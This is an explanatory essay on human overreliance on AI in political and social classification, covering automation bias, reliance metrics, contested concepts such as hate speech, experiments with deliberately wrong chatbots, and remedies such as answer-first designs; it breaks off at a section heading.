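# Overreliance on AI and the Place of Human Judgement in Political and Social Classification

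## What overreliance is, and why contested labels make it hard to detect

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or without the checking that the decision calls for. A doctor who follows a system's mistaken diagnosis is overrelying on it, and so is a caseworker who approves a hundred recommendations in an hour, even if all of them are sound. Psychologists and computer scientists have mostly studied overreliance on tasks with a known answer, such as reading a gauge or identifying a disease. But governments, companies and researchers now also use AI for political and social classification, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech or whether a person is a risky claimant. These tasks often have no known answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a reviewer agrees with the system's output or has stopped checking it.

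The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, who must review or approve an output before it takes effect. How much this helps depends on what the person does with the output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Overreliance is the behaviour this bias tends to produce. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, which researchers call underreliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance is also distinct from trust, since someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*).

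### Commission and omission

These ideas come from aviation, where flight computers had taken over navigation and fault detection. In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguished two kinds of error that people make with such aids. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

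Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and the aided students missed 2.44 of them on average, against 0.18 for students without the aid. It recommended the wrong action on six others, and the aided students followed 3.92 of those recommendations on average, although the correct reading was on the screen. Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. Good average results can therefore hide overreliance, because the aid's successes outnumber the errors it causes.

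In a follow-up with one- and two-person crews, neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify reduced errors of omission or commission. Training that explained both kinds of error lowered errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change errors of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

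Both errors have counterparts in labelling. A content moderator commits the first by approving the removal of a harmless post because a classifier flagged it, and the second by reading only flagged posts and so never seeing the threats that the classifier let through.

### Measuring reliance

To measure reliance, researchers record the person's first answer, the advice, and the person's final answer. Without the first answer, they can't tell whether a person who agrees with a model that an event is a "protest" relied on the model or had already chosen that label independently. A scheme from earlier work by Max Schemmer and colleagues, described in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), therefore counts only cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. That leaves four possible outcomes. In the constructed example below, two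 reviewers each face 40 such cases.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 6 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on AI | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 5 | 0 |

Each reviewer switches to the AI's advice in 29 of 40 initial disagreements, a switch fraction of 72.5 per cent, but reviewer A ends with 14 wrong answers and reviewer B with 4. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two ratios that show the difference. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps after wrong advice, which is 0.40 for A (6 of 15) and 0.73 for B (11 of 15). Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice, which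 is 0.80 for A (20 of 25) and 1.00 for B (25 of 25). A person with perfectly appropriate reliance would score 1 on both.

Researchers disagree on how to score a person who starts out wrong, receives equally wrong advice and stays wrong. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments, found that an older scoring method counts this as overreliance, while Schemmer's leaves it out because the person might have made the mistake anyway. Schemmer's method seems the fairer reading of an individual's behaviour. An institution may still care about the older measure, because its review process has let an error through whether or not the advice caused it.

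### The override rate

Outside the laboratory, reviewers often see the AI's suggestion immediately, so there is no first answer to record. The remaining measure is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject.

Suppose a model assigns 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewer overrides 2 per cent, or 20 labels. Even if every override corrects an error, 80 errors remain. If some overrides change correct labels, more than 80 remain. If only 10 of the 1,000 labels had been wrong, the same 20 overrides could correct all ten errors, and the other ten changes would be needless. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether a reviewer misses most errors or none. If the reviewer sees only items that the model flagged, the rate also doesn't account for items the model wrongly failed to flag.

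The override rate on wrong advice alone would be informative. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, reports this rate. Participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of trials when it came without an explanation and in 37.7 per cent when it came with one, a difference well within chance. The experimenters could compute these rates only because they knew which advice was wrong.

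### Sorting texts and people

Political and social classification sorts texts, people or cases into categories that carry a political or social judgement. Political scientists sort news reports into protests, riots and terrorist attacks to count them, and platforms sort posts into permitted speech and hate speech. A welfare office may mark a claimant as a fraud risk, and a court may rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. Some of these labels can be partly checked later, for example by whether the defendant is arrested again, but no later event will settle whether a family is "vulnerable" or an organisation is "extremist".

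*Metis AI* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. During a disputed election in a country with a recent history of ethnic violence, people share a post two million times in four hours. The post uses an ambiguous metaphor in a regional dialect, and a platform must decide whether it is incitement to violence or legitimate protest. A classifier trained on past moderation decisions flags it with 73 per cent confidence. That figure reflects how closely the post resembles posts that moderators acted on before. It does not show whether they drew the line in the right place, which the two sides in the election would dispute.

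### Gallie's contested concepts

The classic account of such arguments is the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which begins with two disputes about a picture. The first is over whether the artist used oils or tempera. The people disagreeing share an understanding of the words, and inspecting the paint could settle the matter. The second is over whether the picture is a work of art. Here people may agree on every fact about the picture and still disagree, because they differ over the proper use of "work of art".

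Gallie then imagines a championship without scores or official judges, in which the champions are whoever plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each team's supporters believe their team plays the game as it should be played, and can point to real merits in its play. They compete over both the title and the criteria for awarding it.

On Gallie's account, a concept is essentially contested when it expresses a value judgement about something complex, people can rank the parts of that thing in different orders of importance, and changing circumstances can alter what counts as an instance. Rival users must also know that others contest their use. Two further conditions distinguish real contests from confusion. The users must all appeal to a common exemplar, such as an original model or tradition, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what it achieved.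 Democracy, one of his examples, can mean primarily the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, or the continuous participation of citizens in political life. A country may do well on one reading and badly on another. Gallie holds that no general principle can decide which use is best. If he is right, the lack of a correct answer comes from the concept itself, and more data will not supply one.

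Some labels are still better than others. Gallie insists that these disputes are genuine, and that an argument can have force even for people it doesn't persuade. A reviewer who misreads a sarcastic post, or labels it without reading it, has made a mistake under any definition of the label.

It is unclear how far Gallie's theory applies. He wrote about valued achievements, whereas "hate speech" and "terrorism" condemn, and Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, observes that the original thesis is obscure, which has led to diverging interpretations. But a labelling project runs into trouble under much weaker conditions. It is enough that informed people dispute what a category properly means, which is all "contested category" requires. Hate speech easily qualifies, since legal systems, platforms and researchers use overlapping but non-equivalent notions of harmful speech, as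 *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) adds that academic definitions often follow the motives of the research.

The natural response is to write a codebook, a set of definitions and rules for assigning labels, and to count departures from it as errors. This is sensible for many purposes. But *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker and Atkinson, 2026) distinguishes vagueness, which precision resolves, from contest, which it does not. The paper discusses medical education, where examiners must pass or fail trainees on "professionalism", and advises treating thresholds as "defensible commitments, not discovered truths". Similarly, a codebook makes it possible to identify errors by its own rules, but people can still dispute the choice of codebook.

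The choice of definition affects some classifications more than others. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, leaves labour strikes out of its 2024 definition of protest, while another widely used scheme includes them. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three language models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, among them protest, terrorism, hate speech and fake news. As a control, they also reworded a definition without changing its rules. Swapping definitions changed 2.9 to 61.0 per cent of labels, depending on the concept and the model, while rewording changed 1.4 to 22.2 per cent. The 61.0 per cent figure overstates the effect of swapping definitions, because it comes from one-sentence claims that lacked the facts some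 fake-news definitions require. But for assassination, even the two closest definitions led to different labels on at least 19.5 per cent of the texts.

Hate speech was the least sensitive of the six. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that labels based on different definitions of hate speech differed on only 3 to 20 cases per 1,000 across 392 test conversations. Those conversations came from a collection with no hate-speech category, so perhaps few were borderline. Still, people who disagree about a definition may agree on most cases, and a reviewer's judgement matters mainly on the rest.

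### Unaided labels as a yardstick

When researchers have people consult a chatbot that gives wrong answers, they can count the errors directly because they choose questions with known answers. Nobody can do that for the American humanities grants that officials cancelled after sorting them with ChatGPT, because people dispute which labels were wrong. In such cases, overreliance shows up as a shift away from the labels people give before or without seeing a model's suggestion.

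Suppose coders working alone mark 30 of 100 posts as hate speech. A second group, drawn at random from the same pool of people, labels the same posts after seeing the labels of a model that marks 50, and this group marks 44. The model's labels raised the count by 14, out of the 20 that separated the first group from the model. Researchers can measure this shift without knowing the correct number of hate speech posts.

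The shift could be innocent if the model drew attention to coded slurs that the first group had missed. To test this, a third group reads the same posts with suggestions from a model that marks only 10, and the group marks 16. The second and third groups have each moved 14 posts towards the suggestions they saw. The posts were identical, so they cannot explain the difference. Both models may be defensible under some definition, but the outcome depends mostly on which model the reviewers used, and they contribute little judgement of their own.

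Assuming such an effect in advance would be rash. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI advice influences moral judgements even when the advice is inconsistent, but also evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

Comparing labels with those of unaided coders has weaknesses too. Two groups of unaided coders will also differ from each other, so a shift in labels is evidence of the model's influence only if it exceeds that ordinary disagreement. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated contact with an AI adviser could influence the answers people gave *before* seeing the next piece of advice, so the safest baseline comes from people who have not used the model at all. Unaided people also have prejudices and blind spots, so a move away from their labels may be an improvement. The comparison measures the model's influence,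 but judging whether that influence was for the better requires a separate argument.

### The F1 score

Studies of machine labelling usually report how well a model's labels match a set of reference labels, most often made by people. They commonly use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, 20 have the reference label "hate speech". A model flags 25 posts, including 15 of those 20. Its precision, the share of its flags that match the reference, is 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the reference cases it found, is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. Accuracy, the share of all posts on which the model matches the reference, is higher, at 0.85. But a model that never flagged anything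 would have an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.

The score depends on the reference labels as much as on the model. Suppose the coders had seen the model's output before labelling and had accepted eight of its ten false alarms as hate speech. The reference set would then contain 28 cases of hate speech, the model would match 23 of them, and its F1 score would rise to 0.87 without any change in the model. A broader codebook, applied by coders who had never seen the model's labels, could produce the same rise. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart from the score alone, so they need to know which definition the coders used and whether they worked unaided.

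## Experiments in which people consult a chatbot that is wrong

Two sets of experiments from 2026 observed overreliance directly by giving people a chatbot, making some of its answers wrong, and counting how often people repeated the errors. One set used reasoning puzzles and the other used questions about films. None of the questions was political and all had right answers, so the results can't be applied directly to contested labels. Experiments on label suggestions and on chatbots and political opinion are closer to that problem.

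### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an obvious answer that is wrong and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared next to each question. For each question, hidden instructions told the chatbot to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

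The three experiments had 1,372 participants in total. In the first, a laboratory experiment with 359 people, those working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the puzzles correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0 per cent correctly when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong advice. Both chatbot averages include the nearly half of questions on which participants never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

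Across all three experiments, participants adopted the chatbot's answer in 73.2 per cent of the cases in which they consulted it and it was wrong. They rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7 per cent of these cases, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in 7.1 per cent. These are percentages of such cases, not of participants or of all questions.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The experiments recorded people's answers but not how hard they thought. The wrong advice was also the answer that many people reach on their own, since those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer may have been about to give it anyway, and the experiments didn't record a first answer to check this against. A better measure of the harm is the drop in accuracy,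 from 45.8 per cent among people working alone to 31.5 per cent when the chatbot was wrong. Participants opened the chat on 52.8 per cent of the questions with wrong advice, so an overall drop of 14 points means a drop of about 27 points on the questions where they consulted it, assuming that an unopened chatbot has no effect.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for those working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer, and it was about the same after wrong advice as after right advice. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes an experiment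 led by Aalto University that found a similar gap between performance and self-assessment. About 500 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT did better but overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Participants who knew more about AI were more overconfident.

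In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a single question without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it lowered accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the chatbot's advice was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. People who consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). But those with the time limit who rejected a wrong answer usually failed to find the right one.

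In the third experiment, 450 people took part, and about half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer. This group also learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. When the advice was wrong, they answered 45.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 30.7 per cent in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

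Payment and feedback did not shrink the drop in performance from wrong advice, because they also improved performance without the chatbot, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. With wrong advice, the paid group scored about 19 points lower than when working alone, compared with about 12 points lower in the control group. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so it's unclear which mattered more. Feedback of this kind also requires an answer key, which contested categories lack.

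### Film questions and the option to decline

Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people say they don't know an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave wrong answers. Stronger models often answered correctly, although GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question, about a car in an Italian comedy.

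Participants could always decline to answer, for example by leaving the box empty or writing "I don't know". A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer. The table gives the average share of the six questions that participants declined or answered correctly.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
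| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 1a, 314 participants either worked alone or could send each question to the live chatbot, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 new participants and wrong answers recorded in advance, which removed these failures. Participants declined to answer 44 per cent of questions without the chatbot and 3 per cent with it.

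Study 2 added money and confidence ratings. Half of the 812 participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Average confidence among unpaid participants was 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it. Among paid participants, it was 37.7 without the chatbot and 73.5 with it. Going by the averages in the table, a paid participant would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without the chatbot and about 38 cents with it. Paid participants consulted it somewhat less than unpaid participants, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions compared with 5.44.

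People declined less often in Study 2 than in the first two experiments even without the chatbot, perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess. Study 3, with 843 people, therefore dropped the ratings and reminded paid participants of the rules at every question. Payment now made people decline more often, with or without the chatbot. In Study 4, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. The share of questions people declined without payment fell from 35 to 1 per cent, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

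For Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that payment would make people decline more often and that access to the chatbot would weaken this effect. None of the three studies supported the second part. In Study 3, for example, payment raised the share declined by 9 percentage points without the chatbot and by 6 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect was proportionally larger for people with the chatbot, whose share rose fourfold, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

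Payment had a clearer effect on correct answers. In Studies 3 and 4, it raised accuracy only among people with the chatbot. Paid and unpaid participants saw the same kind of wrong advice, so the paid participants must have relied on it less. This suggests that the unpaid participants could also have rejected more of the advice.

### Why people accept the answer

One explanation, which *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes, is that people accept an answer when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. The effect of payment fits this explanation, because payment makes errors more costly. Five earlier experiments with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises, also support it. In those experiments, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. But the effort of checking doesn't explain why people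 became so confident, because someone who knowingly skips a check has no reason to feel surer of the answer.

Fluency might explain the confidence, if people mistake a smooth and definite answer for a reliable one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. But an inconsistency is a good reason to doubt an answer, so this result does not separate the effect of style from that of content. A better test, which neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues ran, would present the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy wording.

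Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a ready answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. If so, people with a chatbot would answer at levels of confidence at which people without one would decline. The ratings in Study 2 don't clearly support that, because confidence also rose sharply. People may have kept the same threshold and felt that they had passed it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare each person's confidence on the questions they answered with their confidence on those they declined.

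Trust probably matters too. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. These are correlations, and Marcoccia and colleagues do not decide between trust, effort and fluency as explanations. The effort of checking seems to be the best-supported explanation of when people check, but trust or fluency is also needed to explain why they feel sure when they haven't checked.

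### Whether deferring is rational

Following a system that is usually right can be sensible even though it will sometimes be wrong. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. If a share *p* of the chatbot's answers is right, the figures from their first experiment imply that people with the chatbot would score 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) per cent on average. This equals the unaided score of 45.8 per cent when *p* is about 0.36. If people treated the chatbot's answers in the same way regardless of its reliability, any chatbot that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time would therefore raise the average score, and one that was right half the time would raise it to about 51 per cent. In Skitka's flight simulations, too, the aided students did better overall.

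There is also evidence that people defer too little. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode 30.5 per cent of the advice, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct.

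Differences in the situations may explain why these results look inconsistent with Shaw and Nave's. The people in Berger's comparison already had an answer of their own to defend. Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to open the chat, and presumably did so mostly when they were unsure.

Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out rational deference by using a chatbot that was nearly always wrong. Deferring to it was costly but not necessarily unreasonable, because participants had no way of knowing that the chatbot was weak on film details. A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering paid whenever the answer was more likely right than wrong. Paid participants with the chatbot reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so most of their answers made sense given their mistaken belief that they were probably right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge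 that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

The case for deferring also depends on what a system does when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate" for each model. This is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered partially. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 50 per cent means it answers 20 of the other 40 wrongly, while a rate of 5 per cent means it answers 2 wrongly.

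Leading models differ widely on this measure. The rate is 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October 2026 (in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*) and 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November (in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*), both at maximum effort. The questions are hard, and even the most accurate model gets only 68 per cent right, so errors should be rarer in everyday use. Still, when the model lacks the answer, a user of GPT-6.2 Astra would often get a wrong one, much like Marcoccia's participants, while a user of Gemini 4 Argon would nearly always be told that the model has no answer.

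Rational deference is therefore a good defence of people who rely on a system for the kinds of questions on which it has been shown to be reliable. The argument is much weaker for contested categories, because people who dispute the definition behind a set of reference labels have no reason to accept that matching those labels makes a model "usually right".

### Making people answer first

The standard starting point for remedies is *To trust or to think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, which tested "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. In one version, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people must give their own answer before they see the AI's. Other versions slow people down, for example with a timer. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting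 AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca's team recruited 200 people online and found that forcing functions worked better than explanations when a simulated AI gave wrong suggestions. However, participants disliked the forcing functions, and those already inclined to think hard benefited most.

Later results are mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. On average they moved 51 per cent of the way towards the AI's estimate, so a pathologist who first said 40 per cent and then saw an AI estimate of 60 would end up at about 50. They moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate is often a good strategy, so this isn't necessarily overreliance, but it shows that committing to an answer first doesn't keep the final answer independent of the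 AI.

*AI Watchdog* cites a less favourable test, in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This test most resembles the official sorting of people. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studied AI-assisted writing, most differences in overreliance between the designs were not statistically significant. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse. Answer-first designs are inexpensive and record an unaided label, which is valuable in itself, but an institution can't assume that they will stop people from accepting wrong advice.

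Berger and colleagues propose keeping the advice away from people entirely. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also working without the AI's advice, breaks the tie. Let *h* be the probability that a person is right and *a* the probability that the AI is right. If all errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

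*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. With *h* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, the terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, for an accuracy of about 83 per cent. A person who gets advice from the same AI and responds to it at the average rates Berger and colleagues found would reach about 75 per cent.

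In practice the gain is smaller, because people and AI systems tend to fail on the same cases. Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by pairing unaided answers that people had already given in the ten datasets. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. Its main drawback is that it needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. When the AI was wrong, it was also about 12 points less accurate than advice. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody looks at the case again, and when a second person was used, their answer matched the AI's wrong answer more than half of the time.

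The procedure therefore works best with an AI that is usually right, which again is hard to establish for contested labels. Even without an answer key, though, it has the advantage that every human label is unaided.

### Splitting the task into parts

Another approach is to divide a question so that people can concentrate on the parts where the AI is weak. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model broke each question into about nine subtasks, passed those it was unsure of, roughly a fifth, to a person, and then combined the results into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual searches, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. The study used only 122 questions across eight datasets, so the exact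 sizes of these changes are unreliable.

Splitting the task made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. The model had divided up the surface topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the subtasks covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A similar problem could easily arise with contested labels. A model that splits "is this hate speech?" into "does it contain a slur?" and "does it name a protected group?" has already chosen a definition, and the people who answer the smaller questions have no chance to dispute it.

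Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7 per cent. But the gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. They were lay people, whom the model outscored by 19 points across the full set of tasks. Experts might have caught more of its errors.

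### Showing uncertainty and giving explanations

A chatbot can also express uncertainty in its answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites an experiment in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, although the effect depended on the phrasing. A standing disclaimer is less useful because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

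Even specific warnings help only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. On the deception tests that Xu and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Showing that confidence to a reviewer would not have helped them identify errors, and might have made some of the errors more convincing.

Explanations often make people less likely to spot an AI's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people made more wrong choices after seeing wrong AI suggestions than when they had no suggestions. Adding the AI's written reasoning increased overreliance further, accounting for about 9 per cent of the variation left after other factors (partial eta squared = 0.086). Highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. Experience helped only a little. When participants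 saw just the AI's label, tutors followed its errors 66 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for online crowd workers.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier research that explanations reduce overreliance when people have to engage with them, have something to gain from accuracy, or find checking the explanation easier than doing the task. Links to sources may work partly because checking them is easier than doing the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the responses listed sources.

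More detail does not necessarily help, though. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested explanations and also displays that broke the AI's advice into separate parts. The displays changed how often people followed correct advice, but neither they nor the explanations detectably changed how often people overrode wrong advice.

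## Crowd workers who review labels suggested by a model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) compared labels that people gave with and without a model's suggestions, because there were no definitive correct labels for what a speaker meant. The 410 online workers produced more than 7,000 annotations, each consisting of one worker's labels for one quote. Workers who saw suggestions adopted most of them, enough to change both the model's measured performance and what the labels appeared to show about the speakers.

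### Labelling conversations about vaccination and city life

The quotes came from small-group conversations in two cities. New Yorkers talked in 2022 about help during the pandemic and how they had decided whether to get vaccinated. Bostonians talked in 2021, before a mayoral election, about issues such as housing, safety and schools. Local partners had written a codebook for each city's conversations. The New York codebook has 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who influenced a health decision and "Mistrust or Skepticism" for doubts about the vaccine.

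Schroeder and colleagues took 200 quotes from each series and had five workers label each one. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. For the New York quotes, a control group worked unaided and three other groups saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4. The first group saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted on the form. The team repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and with GPT-4 on the Boston quotes. Both models are now old, as the GPT-4 version dates from November 2023 and Llama 3.1 from July 2024.

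For the New York quotes, the table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that workers also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| Workers who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Full agreement was most common, at 38 per cent, when the labels were already highlighted. Workers rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew an AI had made them.

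These figures probably overstate how far individual workers moved, because a majority vote magnifies individual shifts. Suppose each of five workers independently has a 40 per cent chance of choosing a label for a borderline quote. The chance that at least three choose it is 32 per cent. If a suggestion raises each worker's chance to 70 per cent, the chance of a majority rises to 84 per cent. The majority result therefore shifts by 52 points when each worker shifts by 30. Researchers usually analyse the majority label, though, so the larger shift affects their findings.

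The suggestions did not save workers time, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted they would. Unaided workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York quote, and those with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds. Some of the difference may be because workers with suggestions also had to rate them. Workers with suggestions still reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

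Suggestions can save time on other tasks. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) had 18 volunteers divide videos into segments and mark crimes and accidents. Suggested segments cut the time by 35 per cent for 72 per cent of the volunteers. Marking where each segment starts and ends is slow, so a suggestion can save more time there than on a task where workers only tick boxes.

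### How reviewed labels raise a model's score

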